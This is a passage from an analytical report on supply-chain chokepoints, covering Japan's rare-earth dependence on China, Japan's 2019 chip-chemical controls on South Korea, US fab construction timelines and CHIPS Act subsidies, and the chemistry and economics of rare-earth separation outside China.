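Political pressure seems to have made Japan more persistent in diversifying its suppliers than high prices alone would have. Vekasi compares Japan with the United States, which faced the same quotas and prices but no embargo, using an index that runs from 0 for a single supplier towards 1 for many. Both countries scored about 0.2 before 2010. By 2013–14 Japan had reached about 0.6, while the United States had slipped back to about 0.4 after an initial rise. By early 2018 China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports by weight had fallen to around 60%. That figure probably overstates Japan's independence, because much of what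 Japan bought from Vietnam came from Chinese mines, and the customs data do not separate the heavy elements from the rest.

Japan then lost some of this gain. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* cites an estimate by the Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese think tank, that dependence has returned to about 70%. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* puts it at 80% just before January 2026. These estimates may not all measure the same thing, and USCC's figure is still about 60%. But demand for rare earths has outgrown Japan's new supply, and consumer-goods manufacturers have little reason to pay more for non-Chinese material while Chinese supplies are available.

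### Japan's second cut-off

China's more recent restrictions on Japan are a harder test of the optimistic reading of 2010. In November 2025, after Japan's prime minister suggested that Japan might intervene militarily in a conflict over Taiwan, China in effect blocked exports of yttrium to Japan. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of all goods with both civilian and military uses if they were for military users or could strengthen Japan's armed forces. The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan*, also makes anyone in a third country liable for passing such goods on, so evasion is riskier than it was in 2010.

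| | 2010–2015 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on all buyers | Export quotas | Licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths |
| Additional restriction on Japan | Stoppage of nearly two months | Tighter controls, still in force in December 2026 |
| Rise in prices outside China | 10- to 45-fold | Up to about 140-fold for yttrium, four- to fivefold for dysprosium and terbium |

Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium-iron alloy in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the same period of 2024, according to Japanese customs figures cited by 杨 (2026) in *日媒算计：今年上半年，日本关键稀土进口暴跌八成*, published in China's state-run Global Times. Imports of yttrium oxide fell by 74%. Japanese firms turned to the United States, Australia and Vietnam but could not get enough. Trade in finished magnets fell less. In August, China's magnet exports to Japan were 17% lower than a year earlier, while exports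 of rare-earth compounds were 48% lower, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). But monthly figures vary a lot, and magnet exports were down 52% in July.

The harm has grown over time. *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) found from company filings that the shortage was beginning to affect the wider economy by July 2026. In October Japan had only a few months' supply of yttrium left and asked the United States to intercede with Beijing, according to *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Yttrium then cost $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 elsewhere, or about 130 times as much, compared with a threefold gap in the model by Alfaro and colleagues. In early December, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태* (유, 2026)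 reported that a panel of Japanese experts thought the government might have to ration rare earths by company and industry if the controls continued.

Even so, the overall economic loss may be modest. An economist at Mizuho Research & Technologies, quoted by StratNews Global, estimated that halving China's rare-earth exports for six months would lower Japan's GDP by 0.1% to 0.2%. That is several times the loss in the model by Alfaro and colleagues, but still small. The damage falls heavily on particular industries, and their protests may matter more to a government than the loss to GDP.

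China has also become more selective about whom it supplies. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026) shows that China exported more magnets in the six months after its late-2025 trade truce with the United States than in any comparable period of the previous four years, but divided them unevenly among its partners. The 2010 quotas hurt every foreign buyer, so firms in many countries looked for substitutes at the same time. If the country that controls a chokepoint cuts off one country and keeps the others well supplied, those others have less reason to build rival plants. This has not worked fully for yttrium, because high prices outside China give everyone an incentive to build them.

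### Japan's controls on chip chemicals in 2019

Japan has also held a chokepoint. In July 2019, after South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers, Japan removed three materials from its simplified export procedure for South Korea. Exporters then needed a licence for each contract, which could take about 90 days. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible displays. Japan said the change was for export security and denied that it was retaliating. It approved some shipments within weeks, so the controls restricted supply and carried the threat of a cut-off but did not impose a full one. Japan lifted them in March 2023.

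South Korean firms replaced hydrogen fluoride fastest. Soulbrain, which already made the liquid form, had expanded its high-purity production by early 2020, and SK Materials began mass production of the gas in June 2020. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than four fifths between 2018 and 2020. Substitution was fast in large part because plants already existed and customers, Samsung and SK hynix, were willing to test new suppliers immediately. But South Korea still bought much of the raw material from China, so part of its dependence on imports moved to an earlier stage of the supply chain.

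EUV photoresist was much harder to replace. Samsung got some from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, which avoided the Japanese licence but still depended on Japanese know-how. A resist from the South Korean company Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests only in late 2021, about two and a half years after the controls began, and Japanese firms continued to supply most of the market. Fluorinated polyimide mattered less than feared because the South Korean company Kolon already made a similar film and Samsung began to use very thin glass in its folding phones instead. No large South Korean fab had to stop because of the controls.

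### From materials to machines

These cases give a rough timescale for replacing materials. Firms that already knew the process added capacity in about a year, a new chemical with demanding specifications took two to three years to qualify, and a new separation plant took about six. Heavy rare earths remained a chokepoint after fifteen years, mostly because separating them outside China was unprofitable. The rare earth case is a poor guide to lithography, where the Chinese government has been willing to pay but the engineering is much harder.

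Smuggling and stockpiling work differently for machines than for metals. A smuggler can hide a few tonnes of metal in a mixed cargo, but an EUV lithography machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it. A stockpile of machines lasts much longer than a stockpile of metal, however, because a factory uses up its rare earths, while a lithography machine bought before the cut-off can print wafers for many years if the fab can get spare parts.

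The return of cheap supply could also weaken substitutes for chipmaking machines. If ASML were free to sell its best tools in China again, Chinese fabs would have a strong commercial reason to buy them instead of less reliable domestic ones. Chinese toolmakers would then lose the customers whose production lines they need to test and improve their machines. Beijing could keep them in business, as Japan did for Lynas. It could require fabs to buy domestic tools, but it would have to accept lower yields or higher costs until those tools improved.

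The findings on innovation also apply only partly to AI. Alfaro and colleagues compare the rare-earth case with American chip controls and cite Nvidia executives' view that the controls have spurred Chinese innovation. But their data measure how users learned to need less of an input, and they found that new production of the input was slow and limited. The closest parallels in AI are a Chinese developer training a better model on fewer chips, or a fab using repeated patterning to get finer features from its immersion DUV machines. Building an EUV machine is more like opening a new mine, separation plant and magnet factory at once, with no way to hire foreign specialists who have done it before.

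## Building chip plants elsewhere: construction times and the CHIPS Act

Since 2020 the United States has been trying to replace some of the Taiwanese and South Korean fabs it depends on, under close to ideal conditions. Nobody has cut it off, its firms can buy every tool on the market, and TSMC is building many of the new plants itself. The target of a hostile cut-off would have few of these advantages, so it would probably need at least as long as the United States to replace the fabs it lost. Its government might speed up construction by waiving permits or paying for night shifts, but this would not help a fab that cannot buy lithography machines.

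### From an empty site to full output

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what a modern fab needs from its site, including a large plot with little vibration, about five million gallons of water a day, skilled workers nearby, and electricity that almost never fails. In February 2021, a grid failure in Texas stopped several chip plants for weeks and cost Samsung alone more than $270 million.

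The owner then goes through the stages below. The time ranges are rough, and a firm that adds a plant to an existing campus can often finish in less time.

| Stage | Months | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 to 18 | Design work, and sometimes earthworks |
| Shell | 12 to 18 | Tool orders, since the slowest tools take a year or more to deliver |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 6 to 12 | Begins in one part of the building while crews finish another |
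| Tool installation | 6 to 12 | Begins once the first section is clean |
| Qualification | 6 to 12 | Begins when one complete line can process a wafer |
| Rise to full output | 12 to 24 | Sales begin early in this stage |

These stages would take four to eight years if done one after another. Because they overlap, a new site usually takes three to four and a half years to start volume production and another year or two to reach full output.

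By VerWey's figures, the shell accounts for only 20% to 40% of the investment, and most of the rest goes to tools. Contractors fit out the cleanroom, where filters keep dust away from the wafers, and lay pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. Then the tools arrive. A single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers.

Once a fab's tools are installed, engineers run test wafers, find the steps that cause defects, and adjust the tools until the yield is good enough to sell chips. A wafer at a leading node goes through many hundreds of steps and spends around three months in the fab. Engineers can test short sequences separately, but if a defect appears only in the finished chip, they may wait three months to learn whether they have fixed it. Each customer also has to qualify its own designs on the new line, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).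 A fab may still be two years away from useful output when its building is completed, although news reports often treat that as the end of the project.

### Construction times by country

VerWey measured how long 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took to get from the start of construction to first production. The worldwide average was 682 days, a little under two years.

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
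|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | not given |
| South Korea | 620 | not given |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Chinese construction became faster. Over the same period, the number of new American projects per decade fell from 55 to 22, while China's rose from 14 to 95. Lack of practice plausibly explains part of the American slowdown, because contractors who build a fab every few months keep their crews together.

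These averages mix small, simple plants with huge ones. Fabs designed for at least 100,000 wafers a month took an average of 655 days to build in China and 731 days in Taiwan, which built only a few. The United States built none of that size. The data leave out the time before construction starts and expansions of existing fabs, which is how TSMC and Samsung often grow.

More recent comparisons show a wider gap. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* compares similar 28 nm fabs and finds that those in Taiwan and mainland China usually start initial production 12 to 16 months after construction begins. American and European fabs typically take more than 24. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* likewise puts the American construction time at twice the Taiwanese one. Several plants completed since VerWey's study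 allow a comparison up to volume production, which comes later than the first production that VerWey and McKinsey measure:

| Plant | Node | Construction began | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto (Japan) | 12 to 28 nm | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC, Kaohsiung (Taiwan) | 2 nm | August 2022 | Late 2025 | About 39 |
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 |
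| Texas Instruments, Sherman (Texas) | 45 to 130 nm | May 2022 | December 2025 | 43 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A (2 nm class) | September 2021 | Late 2025 | About 49 |

On this measure Taiwan looks only slightly faster than Arizona, but TSMC planned older processes for Kaohsiung and then switched to 2 nm, which was still in development, so the plant couldn't sell anything until engineers finished the process. The Texas plant took as long as TSMC's 4 nm fab even though it makes simple analog chips with old technology, but weak demand gave Texas Instruments little reason to hurry.

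In South Korea, SK hynix resumed building its M15X memory fab in April 2024 and opened the first cleanroom about 18 months later. TSMC took about as long to reach the same stage in Arizona, so much of the difference between countries seems to come after the tools arrive.

Analysts disagree about how much permits delay fab construction. VerWey emphasises permits, noting that full federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average, more than twice as long as building a fab. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that permits add only a few months, because builders can work on one part of a fab while waiting for permits for another. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* reports that state and local authorities issue most US environmental permits and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5%. Federal reform would therefore solve only part of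 the problem. For one fab in Malta, New York, local officials processed permits in a makeshift office in a trailer, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* (2022).

Permits can delay the start of a fab project, but they rarely stop one that is already under way. Micron announced its New York memory complex in October 2022 and broke ground 39 months later, after a long environmental review. In October 2024, Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from federal environmental review.

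### TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and its first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, in November 2021. Both reached volume production at the end of 2024.

| Step | Arizona | Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| Construction begins | Month 11 | Month 5 |
| First tools arrive (Arizona) or plant opens (Kumamoto) | Month 31 | Month 27 |
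| Volume production | About month 54 | Month 37 |

TSMC's Arizona plant received its first tools about 20 months after construction began, and its Kumamoto plant held its opening ceremony after 22 months. Most of the difference in total time arose after these milestones, when Arizona took almost two years to reach volume production and Kumamoto took ten months. The comparison is imperfect because TSMC held its Arizona tool ceremony while much of the plant was unfinished.

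In July 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install advanced tools. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, which led to a dispute with American building unions. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona had required a permit and that the project had taken at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan. The company had to help write about 18,000 rules, which cost $35 million, because local authorities had none for a plant of this kind.

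But the delay was shorter than headlines suggested. TSMC (2022) had scheduled production for 2024, and the fab started volume production in the last quarter of that year.

Kumamoto had several advantages. Crews worked around the clock, Japan's government quickly promised up to 476 billion yen, and the site was next to a Sony chip plant with experienced staff and suppliers. The fab also makes chips at 12 to 28 nm, so TSMC needed no EUV machines there and had used the processes for years. Kumamoto is therefore good evidence that a fab for older nodes can start operating within about three years of its announcement, but weaker evidence for how quickly a leading-edge fab can.

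Later Arizona fabs have not gone up faster. In December 2022 TSMC announced that it had started building a 3 nm fab next door, with production to begin in 2026. It finished the structure in 2025. In July 2026 Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected tools to move in during the fourth quarter. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports from the company's October earnings call that installation was under way and that TSMC had brought its target for volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027. That would be about 56 months after construction began, over a year longer than the 4 nm fab took.

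TSMC could probably have built the 3 nm fab sooner. In 2024 it postponed production to 2028 while it negotiated subsidies and changed its plans for the site. *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* reports that it later brought the date forward to 2027, after record earnings. Demand from AI firms seems to have prompted the change. Installation does look faster, since TSMC now expects to go from first tools to volume production in about a year, half the time the 4 nm fab needed. It now has trained crews and a working fab on the same campus to copy.

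TSMC broke ground on the 2 nm fab in April 2025, within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. Chen gives September 2027 as the date for its first tools, 29 months after groundbreaking, compared with 20 months for the 4 nm fab. If installation and qualification again take about a year, volume production could begin in late 2028, though TSMC has promised it only by the end of the decade.

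Building a fab is still quicker in Taiwan. TSMC began the foundations of a fab for A14, its 1.4 nm generation, in late 2025. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* puts trial production at the end of 2027 or earlier and mass production in 2028. TSMC has also added a 3 nm fab in Tainan to its plans, with volume production expected in the first half of 2028.

### What the CHIPS Act paid for

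The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, of which about $39 billion was for manufacturing and most of the rest was for research. The act also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a firm invests in a chip plant. The largest grants for fabs went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). SK hynix was to receive up to $458 million for a packaging plant in Indiana. The government intended to pay in instalments as the firms reached agreed milestones.

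The tax credit was probably worth more than the grants. TSMC's grant covered about 10% of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend in Arizona, whereas a 25% credit on the whole amount would be worth about $16 billion. The credit also has no overall limit, and firms do not have to negotiate for it.

Such support offsets costs that Taiwanese fabs do not have. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that building a fab, excluding equipment, costs at least twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Labour accounts for about half of the total difference in production cost, mostly because US wages are higher. Equipment and materials make up around 60% of a wafer's cost but are priced similarly everywhere, which limits the gap.

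Cheaper competition put Molycorp out of business, but cheaper Taiwanese chips seem unlikely to do the same to TSMC's American fabs, because TSMC owns the Taiwanese fabs too and would hardly undercut itself. Its gross margin was 66% in the third quarter of 2026, so it can also afford higher costs in Arizona. Intel and Samsung are more exposed, because they have to win customers from TSMC to fill their American fabs.

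The act's effect is hard to separate from other causes. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), predicted that the United States would attract 28% of world investment in fabs from 2024 to 2032, compared with 9% without the act. The SIA represents firms that receive the subsidies, so it had reason to emphasise their effect. TSMC also chose Arizona two years before the act passed. The act more plausibly led TSMC to enlarge the project, since the company announced the 2 nm fab together with its preliminary grant in April 2024.

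The Trump administration then shifted from grants towards tax credits, ownership and tariffs. In July 2025 Congress raised the chip-plant tax credit to 35%. Converge Digest's *U.S. semi industry sets sights on $701B market with historic reinvestments* reports that firms had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, so the industry wanted Congress to extend the credit. This deadline may help explain why TSMC started two more Arizona fabs in 2026.

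In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of awards to Intel, most of it unpaid, into a stake of about 10%. Intel got its money sooner and with fewer conditions. The deal had mixed effects on efforts to replace Taiwanese supply, because the cash helped keep the only American maker of leading-edge logic chips solvent, but the government gave up most of the milestones that had tied payments to finished plants.

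Tariffs gave foreign firms another reason to build fabs in the United States. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, with exemptions that included chips for American data centres, and threatened broader tariffs. Under a trade deal with Taiwan the same month, a Taiwanese firm building an American fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of such tariffs, and up to 1.5 times once the fab is finished. A firm building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The lower allowance after completion gives the firm a reason to start another fab.

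The deal also provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring in the rest of the supply chain, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC raised its Arizona commitment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. At a groundbreaking in December 2026, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, and TSMC clarified that it was still $265 billion. These commitments are a poor measure of progress because much of the money is for plants without an opening date.

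### The main projects in late 2026

| Project | Product | Stage or announced schedule |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm logic | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm logic | Tool installation; volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 logic | Construction; first tools in September 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fabs 4 and 5 | 2 nm or newer logic | Early construction; no public opening date |
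| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Early construction; opening by 2029 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A logic | Volume production since late 2025 |
| Intel Ohio | Leading-edge logic | Production in 2030 or 2031 (schedule of February 2025) |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2 nm logic | Production planned to start in 2026, two years late |
| Micron Idaho | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 (schedule of December 2025) |
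| Micron New York | DRAM | Groundbreaking in January 2026; production around 2030 |
| SK hynix Indiana | HBM packaging | Production in the second half of 2028 |

GeekRadar reports that TSMC's 4 nm fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and AMD has validated server processors from the plant. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) confirms that TSMC had started early work on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant by April 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December.

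Intel and Samsung fell behind mainly because they lacked customers. Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025, then slowed construction as its sales weakened. Samsung delayed its Texas fab until Tesla ordered $16.5 billion worth of chips in July 2025. Permit reform would not have solved this problem. Both firms still had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel makes its chip in Arizona, so the United States already has one process close to the frontier, although few outside customers have committed to it.

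### How much capacity has moved

Varadarajan and colleagues forecast the share of logic capacity at nodes newer than 10 nm:

| Location | 2022 | 2032 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% |
| United States | 0% | 28% |
| Europe and Japan | 0% | About 12% |

The American share of world capacity at these nodes is still small. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month. If the world can make between 500,000 and 700,000 a month, that would be about 3% to 4% of the total. Intel's Arizona output probably brings the American share to between 5% and 10%. This is a rough estimate, since neither company publishes the capacity of each plant.

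Another forecaster, TrendForce, has become more optimistic. In March 2025 its *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* put the American share of advanced foundry capacity at 22% by 2030. By December 2025 its forecast for 2030 had risen to 28%, with 55% for Taiwan, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). TrendForce evidently includes older nodes in its definition of "advanced", so its forecast does not imply that the United States will reach the SIA–BCG figure two years early. It puts the American share at 11% for 2021, according to SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025), whereas Varadarajan and colleagues put it at zero for 2022.

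The SIA–BCG forecast of 28% by 2032 still looks reachable, but for partly different reasons. Varadarajan and colleagues counted on Intel's plants in Ohio and Germany. The Ohio plant is now at least five years behind its original schedule, and Intel cancelled the German one in 2025. TSMC has since quadrupled its planned American investment. The American forecast has therefore held up better than the European one, but it now depends more on TSMC. If TSMC slowed its Arizona programme, Intel and Samsung probably could not fill the gap before 2032.

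TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, 张 reports. Once TSMC has built all its announced American fabs, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and newer will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has not said when that will be.

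With a 28% share, American fabs would supply much less than American buyers want. North American customers account for roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue. If they also wanted 75 of every 100 leading-edge wafers in 2032, American fabs could supply 28, or 37% of their demand. If Taiwan's output stopped and these customers bought the entire output of South Korea, Japan and Europe, they would get another 21 wafers. They would still be 26 short, about a third of what they wanted, and everybody else outside China would get nothing.

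AI firms would be in a better position than these averages suggest. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so if the American government gave them priority over phones and laptops, it could probably meet AI firms' needs with well under 28% of world capacity. But demand for AI chips is growing quickly. If they took half of all leading-edge wafers by 2032, American fabs could not supply the world's AI industry even if the fabs made only AI chips.

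### What an American fab still needs from East Asia

Packaging is the most immediate gap, because most of the capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC plans to open its Arizona packaging plant by 2029 (Brown, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*, 2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, aims to start production at its Arizona plant in early 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is turning the Taiwanese city of Taibao into one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases (Morningstar, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, 2026). Until the American plants open, a cut-off of supply from Taiwan would also stop production of most AI processors whose logic chips are made in Arizona.

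HBM will probably take longer. SK hynix plans to stack and package HBM in Indiana from late 2028, but the memory chips in those stacks will come from South Korea. Micron, an American company, makes most of its leading DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Its Idaho fab should produce its first wafers in 2027, and Micron then has to qualify them, turn them into HBM and expand output. Varadarajan and colleagues expected the American share of DRAM capacity to rise only from 3% in 2022 to 9% in 2032.

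Only some suppliers of chipmaking materials build plants near new fabs. Suppliers of bulk gases and common acids often do, because these goods are expensive to transport. Varadarajan and colleagues explain that makers of EUV photoresist are more reluctant because they worry about losing trade secrets and about quality at a distant plant. Cost can also be an obstacle. According to VerWey, one Taiwanese supplier of specialty gases told American officials that a factory in the United States would cost five to six times as much as one in Taiwan. Fabs can stockpile some chemicals, but many have a limited shelf life.

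Experienced engineers are scarce too. TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training and brought Taiwanese staff to Phoenix. It employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. The SIA expects the American chip industry to be short of 67,000 workers by 2030. The dependence on Taiwan should shrink as each fab trains staff for the next, but TSMC still develops its new processes in Taiwan, where the people who know most about a new node work.

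Arizona also gets each node years after Taiwan does:

| TSMC process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| 3 nm | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Nearly 5 years |
| 2 nm | End of 2025 | Between late 2028 and 2030 | 3 to 5 years |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | No date | Unknown |

Some of this delay is deliberate. Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that the technology TSMC uses abroad should stay two generations behind its best at home. TSMC also has practical reasons to start each node near its researchers. Using an older node is less of a handicap for AI than for phones, because a data centre can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them and more electricity. American designers could still build capable AI processors at 3 or 4 nm after a cut-off, but they would first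 have to redesign their newest products.

### How many years of dependence remain

If construction goes as planned, the United States should be able to make a complete AI processor domestically, including packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), around 2029 or 2030. This would be the first commercial product, one of the three dates described at the start of this account. The date depends on packaging and HBM because the logic is already available.

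The 2 nm fab and the packaging plant will need a year or two after opening to reach full production, probably in 2030 or 2031. By then American fabs could probably make enough logic chips for the country's most important AI systems if the government or high prices shifted capacity away from other products. There is little HBM or packaging capacity to shift, because AI chips already use nearly all of it. The announced American plants would replace only part of that supply, so American dependence on Taiwan and South Korea for HBM and packaging will probably last until at least the mid-2030s, eight to ten years from now.

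A cut-off would therefore harm the United States less each year from about 2028, but Taiwan and South Korea would retain considerable leverage well after the first fully American processor is made. New plants are more likely to open late than early. Intel and Micron have both had delays, although strong demand led TSMC to bring its 3 nm fab forward. Leverage from the newest node has no foreseeable end, because TSMC starts each generation in Taiwan and has announced no plan to change this.

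## Separating rare earths outside China

Replacing Chinese rare earths should cost much less than replacing Taiwanese fabs. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, from mines to magnet factories. TSMC has promised to invest more than four times as much in Arizona alone. Progress is slow mainly because few people outside China have run these processes at scale, and because most buyers would rather not pay extra for non-Chinese supply.

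The rare-earth magnet supply chain has seven stages: mining, cracking and leaching, solvent extraction, reduction to metal, alloying, magnet making, and qualification by the customer. Statistics usually combine cracking, leaching and solvent extraction as "refining".

| Stage | China's share | Output outside China | Part of outside demand in 2035 that existing producers could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
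| Mining | About 60% | 64,000 t a year of mixed oxides in the United States and Australia | About 50% |
| Refining, light | About 85% for all magnet rare earths | 12,400 t a year of neodymium-praseodymium | About 25% for all magnet rare earths |
| Refining, heavy | 90% or more | 62 t a year of dysprosium and terbium | No separate estimate |
| Magnets | 93% to 94% | Roughly 15,000 to 18,000 t a year | Well below 20% |

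The last column comes from the IEA and allows for expansions that existing producers have planned. Neodymium and praseodymium are the light elements that make up most of the rare-earth content of a magnet, and producers sell them together as NdPr. In the third quarter of 2026, Lynas made 2,082 tonnes of NdPr (International Business Times, *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%*, 2026) and MP Materials made 1,018 tonnes (Griffin, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026). Multiplying their combined output by four gives 12,400 tonnes a year. This slightly overstates the current rate, because Lynas planned to close its Malaysian plant for about a month of maintenance before the end of the year. The magnet tonnage is a rough estimate that assumes world output of 250,000 to 300,000 tonnes.

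### From the mine to a mixed concentrate

Mining is the easiest stage to move. China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2024, the United States 45,000 and Australia 13,000, according to The Northern Miner's *West speeds up pursuit of China in supply chain race*. MP raised output at its Mountain Pass mine to about 51,000 tonnes in 2025. But these tonnages include a lot of cerium and lanthanum, which are abundant and sell for little. A producer has to mine and process them to get the magnet elements, and if it can't sell them, revenue from the magnet elements has to cover the entire cost.

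Cracking heats the concentrated ore with acid or alkali to break up the minerals that hold the rare earths. Leaching then dissolves the rare earths and leaves most of the impurities behind. Even an experienced company can have trouble with these steps. Thirteen years after Lynas began production in Malaysia, extra impurities in its concentrate slowed cracking and leaching at both of its plants. Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) attributes the impurities to a change in the company's Australian ore and a new crusher that sorted the ore less finely. Two quarters earlier, power failures in Western Australia had reduced NdPr output by about 30%, according to the company's *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 31 December 2025* (2026).

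Many rare-earth ores contain thorium, which is radioactive and ends up in the waste. Lynas used to need a new Malaysian operating licence every three years. Lynas Rare Earths (2026) reported that Malaysia renewed the licence for ten years in March 2026, on conditions that include further research into extracting the thorium.

### Why separation takes so many tanks

In solvent extraction, operators stir a watery solution of mixed rare earths with an oily solvent. The solvent contains a molecule that binds rare earths, usually the heavier ones slightly more tightly, so when the liquids settle into two layers, the oil contains a slightly higher proportion of the heavier elements than the water does. This happens in a tank called a mixer-settler. Plants connect many mixer-settlers in a row, with the oil flowing one way and the water the other.

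The separation factor, β, measures how well one tank separates element A from element B:

β = (A in oil / A in water) / (B in oil / B in water)

In an ideal row, each tank multiplies the ratio of A to B by β, so the number of tanks is

n = ln(final ratio / starting ratio) / ln β

For neodymium and praseodymium, β is about 1.5 with common solvents. Starting from equal amounts, a plant needs about 13 tanks to get neodymium that is 99.5% pure (a ratio of 199 to 1) and another 13 to get equally pure praseodymium. For 99.99% purity, it needs about 23 for each. If β were 10, three tanks would be enough for 99.5%. Real rows are longer than the formula implies, because the liquids never separate perfectly and the plant has to feed some of its product back to wash out impurities. Most producers skip this separation and sell NdPr as a mixture, which magnet makers can use directly.

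The number of tanks needed also depends on the starting ratio. Raising an element from 1% of a mixture to 99.5% takes nearly twice as many ideal tanks as raising it from 50%, whatever the value of β. Dysprosium and terbium often start at around 1% or less. MP Materials (2025) had to install dozens of mixer-settlers for its heavy rare earths alone.

After installing the tanks, operators have to find the right flow rates and acidity for their particular ore. A change in one tank gradually affects the whole row, so they may wait weeks to see its full effect. MP's chief operating officer, Michael Rosenthal, said in November 2026 that the first heavy circuits were performing as expected but warned that even minor disruptions could have effects lasting several weeks. According to the IEA, one of the main gaps in knowledge outside China is data on how rare earths divide between the two liquids,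 so companies may have to work out these settings for themselves.

### Why heavy rare earths are harder to replace

China gets most of its heavy rare earths from ionic clays in the south of the country. The elements are loosely bound to the surface of the clay, so miners can wash them out with a salt solution and skip cracking. These clays are also richer in dysprosium and terbium than most hard-rock ores and contain less uranium and thorium, according to S&P Global's *Rare earth geology tilts global playing field toward China* (2026). The method is cheap, but the acidic liquid can pollute rivers and soil, and stricter environmental rules would remove some of the cost advantage.

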